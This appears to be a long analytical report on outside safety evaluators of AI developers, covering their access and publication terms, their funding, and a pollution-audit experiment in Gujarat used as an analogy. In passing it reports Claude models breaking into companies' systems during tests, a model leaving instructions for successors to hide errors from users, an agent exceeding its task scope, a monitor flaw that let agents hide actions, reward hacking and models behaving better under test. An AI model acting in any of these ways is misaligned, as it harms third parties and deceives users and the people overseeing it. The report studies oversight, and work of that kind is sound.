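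Faculty's role is unclear. In September Anthropic described it as embedded evaluation with access comparable to an employee's, but by 15 October the company was calling all its partnerships except METR's early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. So Faculty, which Anthropic was paying, had less access than METR, which took no money. That should reassure people who worried that Anthropic would give its business partner the leading role, but Anthropic had not yet delivered what it announced in September. It was also in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

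The nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, having already published a pilot review of the previous report. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish because Anthropic puts narrowly scoped investigations in the lowest tier and wants to approve evaluators' reports until it has established a working relationship with them. SecureBio has worked on the subject before, testing GPT-5.5 for OpenAI in April. Anthropic said that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

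A developer has reason to start small with a new evaluator. In the formula from the first section, let *p* now be the chance that the evaluator keeps the developer's secrets, and *d* the developer's loss if it does not. Suppose an outside review is worth *b* = 2 and takes staff time worth *c* = 0.5. If a leak of one chapter of a risk report would mean a loss of 2, the developer should share the chapter when *p* is above 2.5/4, or 0.625. If a leak of its training methods would mean a loss of 50, *p* has to be above 50.5/52, or about 0.97. A developer could reasonably be 80% sure of an evaluator it has just met, and so show it the chapter but not the training methods. A few careful reviews without leaks would raise *p*, and METR reached the highest tier after about a year of reviewing Anthropic's risk reports.

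That argument justifies limiting what a new evaluator sees, but does much less to justify requiring Anthropic's approval of what the evaluator writes. An evaluator that has read one chapter has few secrets to reveal, and narrow redactions would protect those, including any dangerous details about weapons. Anthropic's concern that newcomers may misunderstand its models is fair, but the company can correct mistakes by commenting on a draft, as it has done with METR. Requiring its approval also lets Anthropic block a report that is accurate and contains nothing secret, in which case the public might not learn that the report existed.

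The tiers also give Anthropic something to withhold, since it chooses who examines it and decides when an evaluator moves up. An evaluator in the lowest tier that wants to see more has a reason to keep its first reports mild, whether or not anyone at Anthropic would punish a harsh one. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, made a similar point about access in general, telling Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Anthropic could relieve some of this pressure by publishing what an evaluator has to do to move up and how long the decision will take.

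Anthropic defends its approach by comparing it to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Clubic notes that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot dismiss them, and the examiners report to an authority that can penalise the bank. In November Amodei proposed that the law require embedded evaluators. Until it does, Anthropic can end the arrangement, and METR's main protection is that the public would notice.

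### What METR has published since

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues, published five days after the announcement, does not test the new terms, because the reviewers had none of the access that Anthropic had just described. It was a fairly light piece of work that relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and the reviewers expected future work to come under different terms. The review was still critical in places. A heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on thezvi, summarizes METR's position as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

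METR's two November publications on the speed-up of Anthropic's research are more informative. METR judged that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold, and published that judgement in the same month that Anthropic sold shares to the public. Anthropic had obvious reasons to dislike the judgement, but it kept its promise on vetoes.

Anthropic's redactions are harder to reconcile with the October announcement. Anthropic had redacted most of METR's best evidence from the assessment of its research, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping other developers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, says the agreement's narrow categories include customer data, legal advice and model architecture. The reasons Anthropic gave in November sound much broader.

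The most likely explanation is that the assessment had its own terms. METR began it in August, a month before Amodei's essay, with four researchers rather than the six named in the October agreement. If so, Anthropic did not break the agreement, but it also did not extend the narrower limits to work that was still under way when it announced them. Alternatively, the agreed categories may be wider than the examples suggest and cover details of training and computing power. METR told readers how much was missing, as the October terms would allow. It does not appear to have published anything yet that clearly came out of the new arrangement.

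METR also has an unfinished inquiry into Anthropic's security incidents. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during hacking tests, because someone had mistakenly left the test environments connected to the internet. It found the break-ins by reviewing 141,006 test sessions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that on 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic's first search had missed the sessions involved.

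Anthropic engaged METR to investigate for eight weeks, with an extension possible if both agreed. It offered METR broader access than OpenAI had for the Hugging Face inquiry. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, whereas OpenAI had limited it to fixed dates. Anthropic's employees could also share confidential information with METR. Both companies had missed relevant records in their own first searches, which is a good reason to let investigators choose where to look.

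Anthropic had already told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show that Claude had misaligned goals, according to a list of criticisms by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that thezvi reproduces. The company later walked the letter back. An open connection explains how the models reached real companies, but not why they attacked them. METR could help settle why they did so if it saw enough transcripts.

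The eight weeks that began on 9 September ended on 4 November. By late November, METR had listed no report on the incidents among its updates. That list is incomplete, since it omits the August report on Hugging Face, and the two sides may have extended the inquiry. METR's work at OpenAI took three times as long as planned. If METR publishes a report, it will show whether Anthropic accepts an outside account of its own failures on the terms it announced in October.

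## OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI's Sam Altman responded to Amodei's proposal on the day it appeared, 12 September 2026, by pledging to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" as well. About nine weeks later, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations on narrower terms. One of the four, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

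### From a public post to four contracts

Altman made the pledge in a post on X, so no evaluator had a contract to enforce. His wording was also ambiguous, because a company's employees do not all have the same access. METR gave a more precise standard in October. According to Mother Jones, it wrote that outsiders running experiments on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

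On 22 September OpenAI published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The principles include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them, much as security researchers give companies time to fix software flaws. The delay is harder to justify when assessors find that OpenAI broke its own safety rules, because attackers generally could not exploit that finding.

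Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised more. thezvi reproduces his statement. Balesni is in dispute with OpenAI, but his account fits what Reuters reported about the negotiations in early October.

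The evaluators began negotiating from restrictive terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish anything. Whatever they learned from an unreleased model was confidential, and so were the contract terms, so a tester could not freely tell readers what it had agreed to.

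A pilot in 2026 gave outsiders more access but little freedom to publish. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not disclose what OpenAI redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this.

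### The four agreements

OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model's network.

The table draws mainly on Apollo's and Transluce's accounts of their terms and on OpenAI's descriptions of the work with METR and Goodfire, many of which thezvi quotes. A dash marks a detail missing from those descriptions and from the press coverage.

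| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models secretly undermine their alignment or the company's controls | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | What happens inside models during training |
| Length | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Staff | Six | — | Number not given; OpenAI must approve them | Interpretability researchers; number not given |
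| Models and records | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant code and data, training results | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one internal-only, with raw chain of thought; selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | "Deep access", not specified |
| Contact with employees | Staff whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | None mentioned | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | —; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings |
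| Payment | No fee reported; OpenAI supplies computing power | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI pays for computing power and provides devices and workspace | — |
| Redactions | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| May not publish | What employees say, unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently | No specific bar reported | Results about internal-only models | No specific bar reported |

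Apollo is looking for what it calls subversion, when a model tries to weaken the training or controls meant to constrain it or its successors. OpenAI had already reported a possible example. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Apollo will check four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans two reports, one on the training claim and one on the other three.

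METR will study a single reinforcement learning run, OpenAI's largest. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for its answers. The choice is sensible because OpenAI, in its account of the Hugging Face incident, blamed this kind of training for reinforcing cheating. METR can set its own priorities within the run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's October proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents. The two have agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

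Transluce will assess OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). OpenAI relies on its own tests when it argues that a model is safe, so if they miss deceptive behaviour, the company could sincerely report that it had found none.

Goodfire's role is closer to engineering support. It will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour, and it plans to publish some findings as the work goes on. thezvi thought this looked like contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers, so its work is not an outside evaluation of the company.

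### What employees tell Apollo

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access", the strictest of which concern contact with OpenAI's employees. Apollo can hold substantive conversations only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation goes further, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. Apollo's formal conversations must also be on record.

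Apollo cannot publish a fact solely because someone mentioned it in a permitted conversation. If an authorised engineer says that a monitor was off for a weekend, for example, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and, if the records show it, report it, subject to redaction. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the fact in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said.

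OpenAI has a fair reason for this rule. An engineer may be repeating a rumour or may know only some of the facts, and readers would give great weight to a published remark from inside the company. Readers also benefit when Apollo checks what people tell it.

OpenAI also controls most of the evidence Apollo would use to check. Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and fixed periods. If the weekend fell outside the period, Apollo would need either more access or an attestation, and OpenAI decides on both. The company can withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo would find that hard to enforce, since it would have to judge OpenAI's motive for withholding something it had not seen.

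The rules most deter employees outside the approved group who want to report a problem, because OpenAI will learn about the contact before any real conversation. After the dismissals that autumn, some staff will probably decide not to try. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved group. That helps when Apollo knows whom to ask for, but not when only the employee knows there is a problem.

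### Models the public never sees

According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Almost everything an embedded team learns is non-public, so these redactions could cover far more than the narrow categories that Anthropic agreed with METR. Transluce can tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

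The other restriction bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses internally but has not released, though Transluce will study at least one of them. OpenAI can reasonably object to outsiders describing a product it has not announced, and a public account of an unreleased model's weaknesses might help someone steal or misuse it.

But the ban also covers any model that OpenAI keeps internal because it is too risky to release. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI had already held back its next Astra model over safety worries, because an agent had gone beyond the scope of its tasks. No public source identifies the internal model that Transluce will see. If that model was also held back as too risky, and Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests missed the fault, the public will not learn this from Transluce's report.

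OpenAI's earlier contracts treated a model as non-public if the company had not released it by the proposed publication date, so a tester could wait until the launch to publish. Transluce does not say whether it can do the same.

Transluce will, however, give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside OpenAI's management and oversees the company's safety work. An executive who wants to hide an embarrassing result therefore has to expect the committee to see it. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, and Transluce has not described any duty for it to publish the findings or act on them.

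The same committee can hear disputes. If Transluce disagrees with a decision about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the matter to the company's executives and the committee and, if that is not enough, raise concerns with the committee directly. Transluce names no arbitrator outside OpenAI. Its last resort is to tell the public, and it has said it will report which access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

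### What the critics found missing

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She compared their position to that of an "employee" who has no Slack access and may discuss company information only with approved coworkers.

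Slack matters because messages written at the time can show when a team first noticed a problem and whether anyone told them to ignore it, whereas employees answer an evaluator's questions after the event. OpenAI could argue that Slack also holds customer information, personal conversations and details of model design, which would be hard to separate out. Anthropic faced the same difficulty when it gave METR access to its internal systems, and the two dealt with it by agreeing on exclusions.

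Mother Jones criticised OpenAI's power to approve members of some assessment teams. Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI can screen members only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are defensible, since employers commonly make similar checks before giving newcomers sensitive data, but OpenAI could stretch "conflicts of interest" to exclude someone who had criticised the company. Transluce does not say whether OpenAI has to explain a rejection.

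The most serious gap is in what the assessments cover. thezvi pointed out that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was a main purpose of the embedded evaluators Amodei had proposed. Transluce's review comes closest, because Transluce will see documents OpenAI uses to argue that its models are safe. But an assessor can find that the company's tests are good without learning whether managers acted on the results. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, to cover how test results affect release decisions.

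OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote on X that the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company says it bases access on what each evaluation needs. That is sensible if the evaluation has a clear question, since a team checking one test suite does not need all of the company's documents.

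The lack of standards explains why the four agreements differ and why the parties had to write rules about attestations from scratch. It explains much less well why the access fell short of the pledge, because Altman had named his own standard, the access an employee has. Anthropic had also published a working example a month earlier, although it gave that access only to METR.

OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, so it may still intend to fulfil the pledge in stages. But its announcement did not mention Altman's promise and instead linked the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that, according to the Associated Press, President Trump and leading technology companies signed on 29 September. OpenAI says the accord requires independent assessment of its safety controls, which these pilots plausibly provide. Tomek Korbak, another of the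 dismissed researchers, called Altman's post "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The announcement is consistent with his reading, but also with a plan to deepen access gradually.

### Why all four signed

The terms are disappointing compared with the pledge, but an evaluator deciding whether to sign had to compare them with having no access at all. OpenAI was negotiating with several groups, so each had reason to think the company would go ahead without it. A group that refused would have given up its own chance to look inside the company while the others carried on.

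The terms were also better than OpenAI had offered before. A year earlier, its standard contract language had made the terms confidential. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions. By November, Apollo and Transluce could publish the terms they worked under and explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential.

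These rights also make a weak agreement safer to sign, as the formula from the first section shows. The evaluator in that example had to be at least 62.5% sure that the developer would keep its word. Suppose the right to explain its limits protects the evaluator's reputation and so cuts *d* from 3 to 1, while narrower access cuts the gain *b* from 5 to 4 and *c* stays at 2. The threshold falls to 3/5, or 60%, so the evaluator should be slightly more willing to accept narrow access that it can criticise than broader access that it cannot. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest why a developer might find it easier to let an evaluator speak openly than to give it more access.

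Evaluators that hope for deeper access later also have a reason to start small and, like those in Anthropic's lowest tier, to be polite about it. METR got deeper access to Anthropic by starting with small reviews, and Transluce's planned second assessment would extend its access in the same way.

Apollo said that the terms of the pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). On 8 November, Apollo had published a paper on the "persistent, deep access" that embedded evaluators need to check for scheming, according to Apollo Research's list of posts. Eight days later it announced the pilot "towards" embedded evaluations.

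### Publishing the terms as a sanction

The evaluators' main way to put pressure on OpenAI was to publicize how far the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's statement about employee-level access made the gap hard to deny because it came from a partner that had just signed, not from a rival or a former employee. News coverage of the announcement focused on this gap.

Yet OpenAI knew when it signed that the assessors could describe their conditions. It still denied them access to Slack and insisted on approving contacts, so it probably expected to lose less from the criticism than from lifting these restrictions. The criticism was also general, so OpenAI could answer it by promising deeper access later, without defending any particular refusal. Nothing public suggests that it changed the agreements in the following weeks.

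In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was interpreting the scope of the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen also said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. According to Chen, the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, its transcripts, its monitors and staff, and Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) relays the exchange from TechCrunch.

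The two descriptions may both be accurate. The dispute about training concerns reinforcement learning, and Chen confirmed that the run in question used more computing power than any other reinforcement learning run at OpenAI, which makes it valuable evidence for Apollo's claim about training. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI had found that models can increasingly favour what their graders seem to want over users' instructions as reinforcement learning goes on. But one training run cannot establish whether models attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them. Apollo needs records from internal use to determine that.

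Nightingale's researchers thought the access was insufficient and expected that Apollo would probably have to report an inconclusive result. Such a report would be honest but could mislead, since a hurried reader may take "we could not determine whether the models do this" to mean that Apollo found nothing wrong.

Meinke's complaint was probably more useful to Apollo during the pilot than it would have been in the final report, because OpenAI could still widen the access. Chen's annoyance suggests the post put some pressure on the company, but Apollo could also lose goodwill it needs for the rest of the pilot. The other three assessors did not publicly back Apollo when TechCrunch asked them. They may have disagreed with Meinke or been protecting their own negotiations.

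OpenAI also had reasons to worry about what assessors publish. ITPro reports that California sued the company the week of the announcement, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Anything embarrassing in an assessor's report could become evidence in that case, which may make OpenAI more careful about records of internal use. The lawsuit also makes a credible outside assessment more valuable to OpenAI.

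Neither Meinke nor Chen identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders could not tell who was right. Complaints would be harder to dismiss if evaluators named the record they asked for, the date and the reason OpenAI gave. Transluce plans to list its requests and OpenAI's answers, which comes close to this. If its six weeks began on schedule, they will end around mid-January 2027. Apollo has promised to set out the questions it could not assess, but no source gives a date for its reports.

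## Who pays the evaluators, and what an experiment with paid auditors found

Transluce takes no fee for its OpenAI pilot, so someone else presumably pays its researchers. Who funds an evaluator affects how freely it can speak and whether it can keep working if a developer shuts it out.

### METR's money

METR is funded mostly by donations. The supporters it lists include the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large charitable projects, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Britain's AISI, and people from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. It takes no money from AI companies, though it runs their models free of charge.

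METR's income has grown quickly. In October 2024, its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million in funding, part of a $38 million joint project with the research organisation RAND. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC (2026), so some of that grant presumably arrived later. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked for about $15 million for 2026, split equally among three lines of work. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, nearly five times the $15 million it had asked for. It plans to spend the money on risk assessments, incident investigations and tests of companies' monitoring systems, among other things.

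By a rough calculation, METR's funding commitments would last almost three years without any developer's help. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and 50 people would cost $25 million a year at $500,000 each, a made-up but plausible figure that includes computing. A developer that cut METR off would therefore not bankrupt it, though METR would have to go back to testing public models.

METR could also pay for much of the computing it now gets for free. The credits OpenAI supplied for the Hugging Face investigation were worth about $400,000, less than 1% of the new commitments. But developers do not sell access to unreleased models or internal transcripts. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes METR's disclosure that its access to nonpublic models and its free computing give it reasons to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Paying for computing would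 remove only the weaker reason, the free computing.

METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. People with a personal stake in the companies METR assesses could therefore have provided nearly half its budget. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies.

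Barnes had written that a lack of funds limited METR's recruiting because AI companies were paying so much. By September 2026 she was saying that METR struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* People with the right skills have often worked for a developer, as Barnes did at OpenAI and DeepMind. NPR reports that METR works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Even when donations free an evaluator from a developer's payroll, its researchers will still have friends and former colleagues there.

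### What other kinds of money do

Evaluators can also become dependent on a large donor. Epoch AI received $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and another $22.7 million in October 2026. An evaluator funded this way has little reason to please developers, but it has a reason to keep studying what its donor cares about. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) complain that plans for outside evaluation concentrate on catastrophic risks and neglect everyday harms. They want safeguards against ideological conflicts of interest as well as financial ones, though they admit that the ideological ones are harder to identify. They also have an interest in the matter, since two of them organise a project for evaluating AI in everyday use.

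When a developer pays its evaluator, the evaluator loses its income and its access together. Anthropic's payments to Faculty are the clearest example, although Faculty's parent, Accenture, could easily survive without them, while a small firm could not. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might ask after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?"

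Credit ratings show that the worry is realistic. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. Kalkar and colleagues describe how risky mortgage securities ended up with top ratings. A study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors, found that the agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

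Free credits are like a smaller fee, and evaluators can at least publish their value. In *Financial Transparency*, MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, values the ChatGPT and Codex access OpenAI gave it in 2026 at $120,000. METR calls its free tokens significant but does not give a total when describing its funding.

Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 that year. Its investors will want revenue to grow, and the developers whose models it ranks are among the obvious customers. Investors' money can keep such a company going for a few years after a developer cuts it off, but it also adds to the pressure to find paying clients.

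A government institute such as AISI does not need developers' money. If every company refused it access, it could still pay its staff and test public models. However, the government can change its budget, leadership or mission, as happened at the American institute, whose director left after four days. Government money can also restrict the private evaluators that take it. METR, for example, investigates incidents involving AI agents. In July 2026, agents in AISI's hacking challenge acted against real organisations. If METR were asked to investigate that incident, it would have to examine one of its own donors.

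### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects what inspectors report comes from factories in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report the results to the state regulator.

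An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke auditors' certificates for inaccurate reports. Even so, many auditors had evidently not taken all the readings they reported. Both plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while taking the required samples properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

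For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in an experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
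|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Re-checks | None that affected the auditor | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings unannounced, typically about ten days later |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 52,500 for the more accurate half |

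The average fee stayed at 45,000 rupees in the second year, so accurate auditors gained at the expense of inaccurate ones.

### What the experiment found

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers sent the engineering colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. In 29% of the ordinary audits, the auditor had reported a reading as within the legal limit when it was actually above it. Auditors had reported many of these readings as just below the limit.

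Under the new rules, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report compliance falsely, a fall of 80%, which leaves a rate of about 6%. They also reported more pollution overall. Their readings were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than those of ordinary auditors, once the researchers took the re-checks into account. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.)

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which could include cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

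Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that firms reported more truthfully under the new rules, when plants could not choose them and somebody might check their work. The reform therefore did not work by bringing in more honest firms.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They found some evidence that the second year's accuracy payments helped, though it did not come from the randomisation. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could cancel the effect of higher pay with a bribe if nobody re-checked the readings, and re-checks would do little if auditors could still win business with a reputation for leniency.

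The experiment also lasted only two years, so the researchers could not have seen whether auditors and plants later found new ways to collude.

### What carries over to AI

The result should worry developers and evaluators who rely on evaluators' integrity. In Gujarat, auditors' reports depended on who had hired them, even though the safeguards against dishonesty looked respectable. The regulator there reviewed most audits only as a formality, whereas donors and journalists read METR's work, so METR has more to lose from a false report than a Gujarat auditor did. That scrutiny protects METR, but not every evaluator that might enter the field would have it.

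By refusing fees from developers, METR has removed one of the two pressures that auditors faced in Gujarat. The other remains, because developers still choose which evaluators to let in. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing payment alone, because the researchers changed payment and choice together. If choice was what mattered, refusing fees does less for METR's independence than both its critics and supporters assume.

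The re-checks are the hardest part to apply to AI. Indian law sets a limit for each pollutant, and the engineering colleges measured the same substances as the auditors, at the same outlets and with the same equipment. Most AI evaluations have no such limit and no agreed way to measure. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic had a wide range, and a second team could reach a different figure without either team being dishonest. A fund that paid evaluators according to how well they agreed with a re-check might reward them for giving the answer they expected others to give.

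Even a well-defined AI test can give noisy results. Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, a second set of ten attempts, run honestly, would produce either fewer than two successes or more than four about 30% of the time. An evaluator could lose its bonus by chance unless the re-check included many more attempts, which cost money. Re-checks would work better for facts that leave a record, such as whether a company's monitoring system was running on a given day.

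In both fields, behaviour can change during an inspection. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, which gave plants the chance to run their filters properly that day. Evaluators told NPR that AI models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and the models may then behave better. Unannounced visits prevent factories from preparing, but surprise does not help if a model recognises the test itself.

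Honest audits in Gujarat reduced pollution because the regulator could punish the violations they revealed. If nobody has the power to act on a more truthful report about an AI company, the report changes little except through its effect on the company's reputation.

### Pooled funding and what it would cost

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for evaluators to disclose their financial ties and for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also say that ways of paying auditors without making them depend on the audited company should be "urgently explored". The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce.

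Kalkar and colleagues propose a system like the one in the Gujarat experiment. A law would require companies to pay into a common fund on a sliding scale. An administrator independent of both sides would choose the evaluator for each job, comparing prices only among those with the necessary skills. A company could object to an evaluator for a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not pick its own. The fund would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, whatever they found, and would keep a reserve for repeat tests that no company could veto.

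No existing scheme does all of this. Publicly traded US companies pay a compulsory levy for the board that oversees their auditors, but they still choose and pay the auditors themselves. Three former heads of the US securities regulator urged Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform enacted anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Their experiment used money they had raised, so it does not show that an industry would accept a levy.

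A voluntary pool would be easier to start but also easier to abandon. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta cannot take that money back, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board relies on the company to top up the trust. A fund for AI evaluators would have only a few large contributors, so losing one could leave it short of money.

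A compulsory fund has drawbacks. Whoever runs it decides which risks to test, and a government that wants faster AI development could appoint someone who thinks few need testing. Evaluators would also lose some freedom, because they would bid with a plan and have to justify any change to it. METR, by contrast, found the falsified transcripts at OpenAI on an unplanned visit. METR says that independent funding has been crucial to its most promising research, and a fund that paid only for commissioned work could crowd out such research.

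The shortage of evaluators may be the biggest obstacle. In Gujarat, enough audit firms volunteered to cover all the plants in the reform, so the researchers could assign them at random. AI has only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed evaluators, and far fewer can examine a training run. An administrator who rotated jobs among them would sometimes have to choose between a qualified team with friends at the company and an independent team without the skills. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the fund on training and new entrants, but that will take years.

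A central fund also would not by itself give evaluators more time or access. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to test GPT-6 Astra for five business days and got four. A fund could have paid for twice as many researchers without lengthening the test.

The strongest case is for a compulsory fund that also assigns evaluators and pays for re-checks. Payment reform alone has much weaker support, because the Gujarat experiment did not test it separately. Donors could start by funding re-checks of published work, which need no new law. Brundage and colleagues already recommend that philanthropists, insurers and companies pay for independent reviews of audit quality. A full re-check would require the developer to show a second team the same evidence, including anything the developer had redacted from the first team's report.

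## The terms evaluators ask for, and the laws that could make them binding

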